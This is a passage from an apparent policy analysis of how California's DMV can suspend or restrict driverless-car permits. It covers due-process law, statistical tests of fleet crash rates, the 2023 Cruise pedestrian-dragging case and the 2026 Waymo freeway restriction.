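That reduces the problem, but both people still work for the director. Judges at California's Office of Administrative Hearings hear cases for many state agencies. Using one of these judges would cost the DMV little, since it has issued only a few orders against driverless-car companies since 2021.

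### When a regulator may act before a hearing

The US Constitution forbids states from taking property without due process of law. A permit generally counts as property if the state may withdraw it only for specified reasons, as in California. Even then, the holder isn't always entitled to a hearing before the permit is withdrawn.

The main test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which federal officials stopped a man's disability benefits without first holding an evidentiary hearing. The Supreme Court allowed this and told courts to weigh three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake that a further safeguard would prevent, and how much that safeguard would burden the government and the public interest.

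A robotaxi company can lose a great deal from a suspension, but the public also has a strong interest in getting dangerous cars off the road. The need for a hearing therefore depends largely on the risk of a mistake, which varies with the ground for the order. An official can check in minutes whether a federal recall is open. To find an imminent hazard, the official must predict from incomplete data how the cars will behave, so a hearing is much more likely to expose an error.

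The Court applied the test to two kinds of licence on the same day in 1979. In *Mackey v. Montrym*, it upheld, by five votes to four, a Massachusetts law that suspended a driver's licence for 90 days if the driver refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. The police officer reported a refusal from personal knowledge, and the driver could get a hearing on the day he handed in his licence. In *Barry v. Barchi*, New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing. It ruled for the trainer because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone heard his case.

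California's 21-day limit probably satisfies most of what the Court required in *Barchi*. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed up to 90 days between a suspended bank officer's request for a hearing and the decision. But an independent grand jury had already indicted that officer, whereas nobody outside the DMV has to confirm that a fleet is an imminent hazard. California also sets no deadline for a decision, which is another weakness because the Court in *Barchi* criticized New York for giving its racing board up to 30 days after a hearing to decide.

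5 U.S.C. § 558(c) also requires federal agencies to give a licence holder written notice of the relevant facts, and a chance to show that it complies or to fix the problem, before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence. An agency can skip these steps if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. A company would therefore usually get a chance to fix a fault it didn't know about, but could face proceedings straight away if it knew and did nothing.

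The California DMV isn't a federal agency, so § 558(c) doesn't bind it. Its own rules don't guarantee that a company can avoid an order by fixing the fault during the 30 days' notice, but they should. If a company repairs its software in a week and proves that the repair works, a suspension that begins three weeks later doesn't make anyone safer.

### Trucks, aircraft and medical devices

The DMV says its definition of an imminent hazard follows federal transport standards. Federal law uses the same term when officials order a trucking company to stop operating, but it requires an opportunity for review within ten days of the order. In California, a company that takes all five days allowed to request a hearing may have to wait until the 26th day for one.

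Aviation has a faster check, and it comes from outside the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificates that pilots and airlines need to fly. An appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, ordinarily puts the order on hold until the Board decides. If the FAA finds an emergency, it can make the order take effect at once. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review that finding, and the Board must answer within five days. If the Board finds no emergency, it puts the order on hold. It must decide the whole appeal within 60 days.

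Under medical-device law, the FDA must offer the manufacturer an informal hearing before suspending a device's approval. If it then finds a reasonable probability that continued distribution of the device would cause serious harm or death, it must temporarily suspend the approval and move quickly to withdraw it permanently. When this process would be too slow, the FDA can order a company to immediately stop distributing a dangerous device, with a hearing within ten days.

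| Order | What the regulator must find | First hearing or review | Who conducts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV immediate order for dangerous performance | Imminent hazard | Within 21 days of a request | The DMV |
| Federal order stopping a trucking company | Imminent hazard | Within 10 days of the order | The federal Department of Transportation |
| FAA emergency order | An emergency affecting air safety | Within 5 days of a request | The National Transportation Safety Board |
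| FDA suspension of a device's approval | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Before the order | The FDA |
| FDA order to stop distributing a device | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Within 10 days of the order | The FDA |

The FDA takes less risk by holding a hearing before it suspends an approval, because a suspension has a limited effect on devices already in use. Suspending a pacemaker's approval keeps new units from reaching hospitals but doesn't switch off those already in patients. Suspending a fleet's driving permit takes every car out of service, which makes a mistaken order more harmful and a late one more dangerous.

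The aviation procedure would therefore suit driverless cars better. Its early review decides only whether the danger is too urgent to wait for the full appeal, so an outside judge can rule quickly. But a company can't gather much expert evidence in 48 hours, and few judges will want to overrule a safety regulator after a week. The review would still discourage the DMV from calling a danger imminent merely to avoid giving 30 days' notice.

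### One crash on two calendars

Suppose one of a company's 200 driverless taxis turns left across the path of a cyclist at dusk and breaks her leg. Its recordings show that the software wrongly predicted that she would stop. The company reports the crash on the fifth day, and the DMV is ready to act on the tenth. The fault may or may not be an imminent hazard, so the DMV considers both procedures.

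The calendar assumes that the company requests a hearing on the last permitted day and that the hearing officer takes 20 days to decide.

| Days after the crash | With 30 days' notice | With an immediate order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The company receives the notice; the taxis keep running | The company receives the order; the taxis stop |
| 15 | The taxis keep running | Last day to request a hearing |
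| 20 | Last day to request a hearing before the order takes effect | The taxis remain stopped |
| 36 | The taxis keep running | Last day for the DMV to hold the hearing |
| 38 | The DMV holds the hearing | The taxis remain stopped |
| 40 | The order was due to take effect, but the DMV must postpone it | The taxis remain stopped |
| 56 | The taxis keep running | The hearing officer decides |
| 58 | The hearing officer decides; the taxis stop if the DMV wins | The taxis remain stopped if the DMV has won |

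With notice, the fleet of 200 taxis runs for 58 days after the crash, or 11,600 taxi-days. If the hearing officer had decided before the notice ran out, the fleet would have run for 40 days, or 8,000 taxi-days. With an immediate order, it runs for ten days, or 2,000 taxi-days. But if the company then wins the hearing, 200 taxis will have stood idle for 46 days over a danger the DMV could not prove.

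If the DMV has given notice, possibly dangerous taxis stay on the road during the 20 days the hearing officer spends on the decision, so the DMV has a strong reason to hurry. If it has issued an immediate order, the taxis are already off the road. The delay then hurts the company and its passengers, and the DMV has much less reason to finish quickly, so a deadline for the decision matters most in this case. Under aviation's timetable, an outside judge would have decided by day 17 whether the danger was urgent enough to keep the taxis off the road.

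## How many incidents show that a system has become unsafe

At a hearing, the DMV would have to explain why one, three or ten crashes showed that a fleet had become dangerous. Serious crashes are rare, so luck can make a safe fleet look dangerous for a month or a dangerous one look safe for much longer. Officials can calculate how much of a fleet's record luck might explain, but ruling out luck often takes far more miles than the fleet has driven. Regulators who act sooner usually rely on the cause of a particular crash.

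### Miles without a death

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so we can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 3/n. This rule of three comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. After 100 operations without one, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

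American roads had about 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. Kalra and Paddock made this argument well known in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would need 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone. The required mileage has risen since then because human driving has become safer.

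Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, which would be just short of the requirement even if nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars. One death would raise the requirement to about 465 million miles, and two would raise it to about 617 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes freeways and country roads.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner, but still not soon enough for a new permit. If nobody is hurt during the 50,000 driverless test miles that California requires, the rule of three only excludes rates above 60 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, puts the rate for human drivers in Waymo's cities at 1.49. A test without injuries therefore doesn't rule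 out that the cars have injury crashes 40 times as often as human drivers.

### Testing whether the rate has doubled

Once a fleet has had some serious events, the DMV needs to know whether there have been too many. California has not set a permitted rate, so suppose it is one serious event per million miles. A fleet at that rate would average five events over five million miles. If the average is m, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k events as e^(−m) × m^k / k!.

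These chances add up to about a 3% probability that a fleet at the permitted rate would have ten or more events, so ten events are fairly good evidence that something is wrong. But a fleet whose true rate had doubled would reach ten only about 54% of the time, so a regulator that waited for ten would miss almost half of such fleets. With four times the mileage, the regulator can tell the two kinds of fleet apart much more reliably.

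| Miles driven | Events expected at the permitted rate | Events needed to act | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% |
| 20 million | 20 | 29 | 3.4% | 97% |

The extra certainty takes longer to reach, and more serious events can happen in the meantime. A fleet of 200 taxis that each drove 150 miles a day would need almost two years to cover 20 million miles. If its rate of serious events had doubled, it would have about 20 more of them in that time than the permit allowed.

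A regulator can avoid some of this by requiring less evidence for milder measures. If it acted on eight events in five million miles, it would catch 78% of the fleets whose rate had doubled, but it would also flag 13% of those whose rate had not changed. This threshold would be a poor basis for stopping a service but a reasonable one for demanding information or temporarily limiting fleet size.

### Checking every week

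Regulators check a fleet repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a large fleet drives five million miles a week, and the DMV tests each week's record separately, acting if there are ten or more events. A fleet that stays exactly at the permitted rate has a 3.2% chance of a false alarm in any one week, but an 81% chance of at least one in a year. If the DMV instead retests the running total every week, false alarms accumulate more slowly because the records overlap, but they still accumulate for as long as the checks continue.

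The statistician Abraham Wald developed a solution during the Second World War, the sequential probability ratio test. The regulator keeps a score that measures how much better a higher rate explains the record than the permitted rate does:

score = k × ln(r₁/r₀) − (r₁ − r₀) × m

Here k is the number of events, m is the distance in millions of miles, r₀ is the permitted rate and r₁ is the rate the regulator wants to detect. If the permitted rate is one event per million miles and the regulator wants to detect a rate of two, each event adds 0.693 to the score and each million miles subtracts 1.

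The regulator also chooses two limits in advance. If it accepts a false-alarm chance of a and a chance b of missing a doubled rate, it acts when the score reaches ln((1 − b)/a) and clears the fleet when the score falls to ln(b/(1 − a)). With both chances at 5%, the limits are about +2.94 and −2.94. Here is how a bad run might look:

| Event | Million miles driven so far | Score after the event |
|---|---|---|
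| 1 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.57 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 2.06 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 2.45 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 3.05 |

The score passes the upper limit at the eighth event, halfway through the five million miles of the earlier test. A fleet with no events would reach the lower limit after 2.94 million miles. On average, the test needs seven or eight million miles to detect a doubled rate and about nine million to clear a fleet at the permitted rate. A single test with the same chances of error needs about 17 million. The regulator can check the score as often as it likes, because the limits already allow for continuous checking.

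The test has two weaknesses for a permit without an expiry date. A fleet that passes may get worse later, so the regulator has to keep repeating the test, and each repeat could raise a false alarm. The formula also assumes that events are independent. Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut had essentially one cause, so counting them as separate events would push the score past any sensible limit in one evening.

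### What the numbers leave out

Most of the evidence on driverless crash rates concerns Waymo, because it publishes its mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to its 271.3 million miles and reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance, the reduction is very probably at least 85%.

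Teoh and colleagues, who do not work for Waymo, reached a similar conclusion with different methods. They used federal crash reports to count crashes in which a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. The results for single cities are much less certain. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there in about 555,000 miles. Its true rate could have been anywhere from one-eighth to nearly four times the human rate.

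**Exposure.** Waymo had 16 of these crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024. Its mileage more than quadrupled over the same period, so its crash rate fell by about a third, though that could be luck because there were so few crashes in 2023. An official who looked only at the number of crashes would have thought the fleet was getting worse. The crashes and the miles must also come from the same cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but it divided incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone.

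Researchers have no usable mileage data for most other companies, because no national rule requires companies to report it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and humans have. That method covers every company that reports crashes, but it can't show whether any company's cars crash too often. California's new quarterly mileage reports should help, at least within the state.

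Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the 736 crashes they assessed, from all companies, too minor for a reasonable person to report. They marked 39 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes only as "maybe" reportable, and excluding those would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human one instead of 68%. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, which reduces injuries without making the driving any better. Waymo answers that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in its car, are also down by 82%.

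Human drivers fail to report about a third of their injury crashes to the police, while driverless-car companies must report even small crashes. Comparing the two without correcting for this makes human drivers look safer than they are. In June 2025 the federal government raised the amount of damage that triggers a report, so a company's reported crashes could fall sharply that summer without any change in how its cars drive.

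Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's cars do better than human drivers on either benchmark, but by very different margins. A regulator that writes "safer than a human driver" into a permit should specify the benchmark in advance, or each side will choose the one it prefers at the hearing.

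Some critics want a higher standard than the average human driver. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported the institute's findings under a headline calling the human-driver bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below the human average does not make a fleet "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A careful and competent driver, the standard in British law, would be a better comparison. But nobody records how many miles such people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly.

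**Software changes.** Waymo usually pools crashes from all its software releases, which gives it enough miles to measure the overall effect of its service. But pooling can hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet has had 100 serious events in 100 million miles, and a new release then has ten in its first five million. The release has doubled the rate, yet the pooled rate has risen only from 1 to 1.05 per million miles. If the regulator restarts the count with each release, it must again rely on a test that misses almost half of such increases.

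A company could reduce this problem by giving a new release to half its fleet and comparing the two halves on the same streets in the same weeks. The comparison would still need many miles, but weather, traffic and reporting rules would affect both halves equally. Caution is also needed when a company starts using a new kind of road. Waymo's comparisons leave out freeways, so its good record on city streets is weak evidence about its safety on freeways, from which California barred it in November 2026.

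### When one crash is enough

NHTSA treated Pony.ai's rounding error as a safety defect after a single crash that hurt nobody. No test of crash rates would have supported that conclusion, but NHTSA could reach it because engineers had found the fault and other cars running the same code could have failed in the same way. The California State Assembly paper reports that federal investigators also looked into hard braking by Cruise's cars after several rear-end collisions, and closed the case once Cruise had recalled the software to correct its miscalculations.

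The sequential test helps explain why a single crash can sometimes be enough to show that a system has become unsafe. The more a fault raises the likelihood of an event, the more that event adds to the score. Being hit from behind at a red light happens to good drivers and bad ones, so it adds little. Suppose instead that a healthy fleet would drive through a red light and hit someone once in a billion miles, and a fleet with a particular fault would do so once in ten million. The fault makes the crash 100 times as likely. If one happens after five million miles, the score is ln(100) minus about 0.5, or 4.1, well past the limit of 2.94.

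This reasoning is easy to abuse, because after any strange crash somebody can imagine a fault that would have made it likely, and every such crash will then look decisive. The factor of 100 has to come from evidence other than the crash. Engineers might reproduce the failure in simulation, find the error in the code, or find near misses with the same cause in older recordings.

A confirmed fault also lets the regulator estimate how often it will cause collisions before more people are hurt. Suppose a fleet meets turning trams 800 times a day, and engineers replay old recordings and find that the software misjudges one tram in 2,000. That means a mistake every two and a half days. If one mistake in 50 ends in a collision, the fleet will hit a tram about once every 125 days, with a 62% chance of at least one collision during a four-month investigation. This estimate would give the DMV a much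 better case for an immediate order than one collision alone. The DMV would also know which restriction to impose, because keeping the cars off streets with trams would remove the danger.

Investigating causes also helps a regulator avoid blaming a company for other people's driving. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, Waymo's car struck the other party in only 11 of its 64 driverless crashes. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. A simple count would give that crash the same weight as one in which a speeding driver hit a stationary Waymo, but the detached wheel matters more to a regulator because other cars in the fleet may have the same weakness.

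Regulators still need crash rates to detect dangers that nobody has traced to a cause. An update might make a fleet slightly worse at judging gaps in traffic, cyclists' intentions and wet roads, without introducing a single error that engineers could find. Crash rates are also useful when a company denies that a fault exists, or fixes one fault while others remain. But a low overall crash rate is a weak defence once a fault is confirmed, as Cruise found after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

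### If the suspended cars were safer than human drivers

If a regulator stops a fleet that crashes less than human drivers do, some of its passengers will travel with worse drivers. Slotkin argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) that people overrate their own driving and so slow the adoption of cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

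This is a serious argument, but its strength depends on how many miles the order affects. If the 200 taxis that stood idle for 46 days in the earlier calendar would each have driven 150 miles a day, the suspension removed 1.38 million miles. If human drivers replaced all those miles and the fleet was as safe as Waymo's published figures suggest, there would be about four extra injury crashes. The rates from Teoh and colleagues imply fewer than two. At the national death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.014 deaths over that distance, so even if the taxis never killed anyone, the suspension would have roughly one chance in 70 of causing a death. The real effect would probably be smaller, because some passengers would take a bus or stay at home, and nobody would replace the miles that taxis drive empty.

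Slotkin's concern is much stronger for an order that stops a national service for years, or for a series of orders that discourages companies from developing the technology at all. Regulators could also slow adoption by doing too little. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, involving Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. A regulator that acts early on a known fault may help the rest of the industry keep its passengers.

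The comparison with human drivers also leaves out the most useful alternative, the same fleet with the fault repaired. If keeping taxis away from trams for two weeks prevents most of the danger, the public keeps nearly all the benefit of the safer cars. The objection is strongest when the DMV wants to stop the whole fleet and its only evidence is a run of ordinary crashes. It may then be taking safe cars off the road because of bad luck, and it can't tell the company what to fix.

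## The suspension of Cruise's driverless fleet in California

Two months before the crash that led to Cruise losing its driverless permits, the California DMV had to decide how to respond to a series of less serious incidents. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise, which was about 80% owned by General Motors (GM), to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. Within days, according to the California State Assembly paper, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire engine.

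### A voluntary cut in the fleet

The DMV's only formal powers at the time were to suspend or revoke permits. It instead asked Cruise to halve its active fleet until the department finished investigating and Cruise took corrective action, according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision*. Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported. The DMV reserved the right to suspend or revoke the permits if it found an unreasonable risk, according to Firehouse's *Boost in Crashes Involving Driverless Cabs Has CA Officials Applying Brakes* (2023).

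An agreement like this is quick, and the regulator doesn't have to prove anything. Cruise had good reason to accept because the DMV could have stopped the whole fleet. But if Cruise had sent out 200 cars one night, the DMV would still have needed a separate legal ground to act. The cut roughly halved the number of dangerous situations the fleet would meet, but it didn't fix faults in the software, so each remaining car would handle those situations just as badly as before.

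Cruise was already hoping to grow again. The DMV's director was due at its offices on 3 October to discuss expanding the fleet.

### The collision of 2 October 2023

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash in detail. Its analysis appears in Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024), along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what Cruise told the authorities.

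At about 9:29 p.m. a pedestrian crossed 5th Street at Market Street against the signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and fled. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. The Cruise car had started braking a quarter of a second before it hit her and was still travelling at 18.6 miles per hour.

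Cruise later said its car "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent concluded more cautiously that the car might not have been able to avoid her and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. The more serious failure came after the impact.

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | The car moved off again, with her underneath |
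| 5.8 | The car detected that its wheels were turning unevenly and began an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the car used to locate a collision could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The system therefore recorded a side collision, and the car tried to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal collision. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so it kept driving and reached 7.7 miles per hour.

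The car never detected that a person was underneath it. It stopped only because of the uneven wheels, and could otherwise have kept looking for a place to stop for up to 100 feet or a full block. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona saw.

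### What officials saw on 3 October

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging before they briefed the DMV. An engineer worked it out from the car's data and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m., and staff discussed it at a meeting of more than 100 people at 6 a.m. By 6:28 a.m. they had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed it. Their plan for the 11:30 a.m. meeting with the DMV was to play the video and answer questions, and nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging at that meeting.

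In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the California DMV wrote that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the car's later movement from another agency. Hull and Welch (2023), in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, identified that agency as NHTSA and reported Cruise's reply that it had shown the DMV the entire video.

The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. They concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but that a poor internet connection might have kept officials from seeing the end. The DMV's later requests support Cruise's account of which video it played. On 10 October the department asked for footage with "the nine camera views". When Cruise showed a six-camera version three days later, an official reportedly objected that it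 was not the video they had seen.

Some evidence also supports the DMV's account. The meeting agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, and one Cruise employee at the meeting agreed with the DMV that the presenter hadn't shown the full video. A forensic check of his computer was inconclusive. Most likely, he opened the full video and officials missed the end because it froze or they looked away. The car's first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second, so if the picture froze near that moment, the car would have seemed to stay stopped.

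It is harder to tell whether anyone meant to hide the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon and played it without trouble to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, who noticed the second movement and asked about it. That would have been strange if Cruise was trying to keep the dragging secret from the DMV. But some employees recalled hearing that colleagues felt lucky the DMV hadn't noticed, and nobody corrected the DMV's misunderstanding. Cruise didn't give the DMV a copy of the full video until 13 October.

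The Assembly paper mentions claims that Cruise misled the DMV by pausing the video. The pause the lawyers describe happened an hour earlier, in a meeting with NHTSA, where the presenter stopped the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it.

The lawyers found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. However, they were working for Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) also points out that the lawyers described Cruise's internal discussions at length but wrote almost nothing about its dealings with GM.

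A written report to the DMV could have prevented much of this dispute. Although the crash was the most serious in Cruise's history, the company concluded that it did not have to submit one because the car was operating under a deployment permit.

### The orders of 24 October

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect on 24 October. That was 22 days after the crash, the same interval as in Pony.ai's case, and 11 days after the DMV received the full video. Each order cited both how the car behaved and what Cruise failed to disclose.

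| Permit | Ground based on the car's behaviour | Ground based on disclosure | Time to request a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The vehicles are "not safe for the public's operation" | Cruise misrepresented safety information | 5 days |
| Driverless testing | Public safety requires immediate suspension | Cruise's omission makes testing an unreasonable risk | 60 days |

**Unsafe performance.** The DMV relied on how the car had behaved rather than on a crash rate, because this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. It wrote that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a crash involves a pedestrian. The wording was tentative, but the order stopped the whole fleet. Cruise had told officials on 16 October that the collision had triggered a programmed manoeuvre, so other cars with the same software could do the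 same thing. The company confirmed the defect in a recall report nine days after the orders.

The car that hit the pedestrian was in commercial service, but the California DMV (2023) also counted the crash against the testing permit because Cruise's driverless test cars might react in the same way. This was reasonable because, if the DMV had suspended only the deployment permit, Cruise could have kept testing cars with the same fault.

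Cruise had more room to dispute the misrepresentation ground. It could have argued that it had played the full video and that staying silent about part of it was not misrepresentation. The DMV had the better case whether or not Cruise played the full video, because officials were bound to be misled if Cruise described the crash without mentioning that the car had driven on with a woman underneath. The DMV made its order easier to attack than necessary by stating as fact that Cruise had not shown the footage.

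The two grounds called for different remedies. Cruise reported on 2 November that it had developed a software update that would have kept the car stationary. If the DMV had confirmed that the update worked, it would have had much less safety reason to keep the fleet off the road. But the update was no evidence that Cruise would be open about its next crash.

### What Cruise could still do, and how it could return

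In the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the California DMV said that the suspension had no set length and that Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Because Cruise held separate permits for each kind of operation, the DMV could stop its driverless operations without ending all its testing on public roads. KQED reported that the CPUC then suspended Cruise's permission to carry members of the public.

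The form for requesting reinstatement needed little more than a signature. The DMV set out what it wanted in a separate list of questions, which the lawyers summarise in a footnote. It asked Cruise to:

- identify the root cause of the crash and show how it had tested any changes
- describe changes to its safety procedures, hazard analysis and training concerning pedestrians and other vulnerable road users
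- analyse whether the car's second movement posed an unreasonable risk
- explain why it had not shared complete, unedited data at first, and what it had changed so that it would do so in future
- hand over everything it had given NHTSA for its investigation

These questions covered both grounds but didn't specify what result would be good enough, such as a number of simulated collisions without a second movement. The question about incomplete data was also based on the premise that the DMV was right about the central dispute, so Cruise would have had to concede the point or reopen the argument while asking for its permits back. Cruise's case shows why a regulator should state its requirements in terms that a company can meet without first admitting fault.

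### The national halt and the penalties

On 27 October Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere. Hull and Welch reported that it had 400 cars in San Francisco and another 200 in Austin, Houston and Phoenix, where the California DMV had no authority. The San Francisco figure probably includes cars not in use, since it is well above the limits Cruise had accepted in August. The recall covered 950 driving systems. In December Cruise cut 24% of its staff, and by late January 2024 eleven people involved in the briefings had left.

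The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) opened its case on 1 December with the *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), which ordered Cruise to show why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000 and later raised its offer to the maximum of $112,500, which was $7,500 for each of the 15 days for which it had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). San Francisco's transport agency had asked for an independent investigation, but the CPUC declined and relied on the lawyers' report, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). SFist also reports that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million in a settlement.

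Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging. In September 2024, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. By then it had found four earlier reports that needed more detail and had amended them. The order was to run for two years, with an optional third, and required quarterly meetings, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

In November 2024 Cruise settled a criminal charge over its first written report to NHTSA. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced the terms in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise paid $500,000 and accepted a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which let prosecutors pursue the charge if the company broke the terms. It admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal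 investigation. The admission undercuts the lawyers' finding on intent, at least regarding NHTSA, though it doesn't settle what Cruise's staff intended when they met the DMV.

Cruise was restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas by September 2024, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. It never regained its driverless permits in California. The Assembly paper puts GM's decision to stop funding Cruise in October 2024 or earlier, but GM announced it on 10 December. The earlier date also fits poorly with the Justice Department's agreement, under which Cruise was still due in mid-November to run a safety compliance programme for three years. GM kept the technology for driver assistance in personal cars.

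### What the permit added to a recall and fines

On 3 October Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event. The cars were still carrying passengers three weeks later. Once the DMV suspended the driverless fleet, the decision was no longer Cruise's to make, at least in California. A recall would probably have led to a repair eventually, but Cruise filed one only after the suspension.

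The three fines came much later and totaled about $2.1 million. Cruise had spent $1.4 billion in 2023 by late October, so this was less than half a day of its spending. Fines alone would have given Cruise little financial reason to change how it dealt with regulators. The suspension stopped its main service and let the DMV demand an explanation before the cars could return.

The DMV could not stop the cars in Texas or Arizona, whereas the recall applied nationwide. The suspension also did not establish what officials had seen on 3 October, and the most detailed account still comes from lawyers hired by Cruise and GM. If the DMV had acted as soon as it received the full video, the cars would have stopped 11 days earlier.

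### Why Cruise closed

The insurance institute researchers whose crash figures are cited above give the 2023 crash too much weight when they treat it as enough to shut down Cruise's programme. GM kept funding Cruise for more than 13 months after the suspension, and when it stopped, it cited the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. Cruise was already spending heavily before it lost its permits. Its own lawyers blamed the suspension on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, problems that would have been expensive under any regulator.

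But the suspension made the other problems worse. Cruise lost more than a year of driverless service in its main market while Waymo continued to grow there, so the suspension probably caused some of the competition that GM cited. Waymo's growth under the same DMV suggests that California's permit system did not by itself make a robotaxi business impossible. GM might well have closed Cruise anyway, given the cost, but the suspension probably led it to do so sooner.

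## The restriction of Waymo's driverless cars on California freeways

The California DMV had more choices when it acted against Waymo in November 2026 than it had with Cruise in 2023. It narrowed Waymo's permits rather than suspending them, so the company's driverless cars had to leave the freeways but could still carry passengers on other roads.

### The partial restrictions in § 228.22

Since April 2026, the California DMV has been able to restrict a deployment permit when it decides that a problem doesn't require a full suspension or revocation. Section 228.22 lists the main restrictions, shown here with an invented example of a problem each would suit.

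| Restriction | A problem it suits | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller daily fleet | Stalled cars block streets faster than staff can retrieve them | Each remaining car drives as badly as before |
| Smaller area | The cars misjudge trams, which run in only one district | The same fault may matter elsewhere |
| Fewer road types or weather conditions | The cars fail in fog | The cars may have related faults in clear weather |
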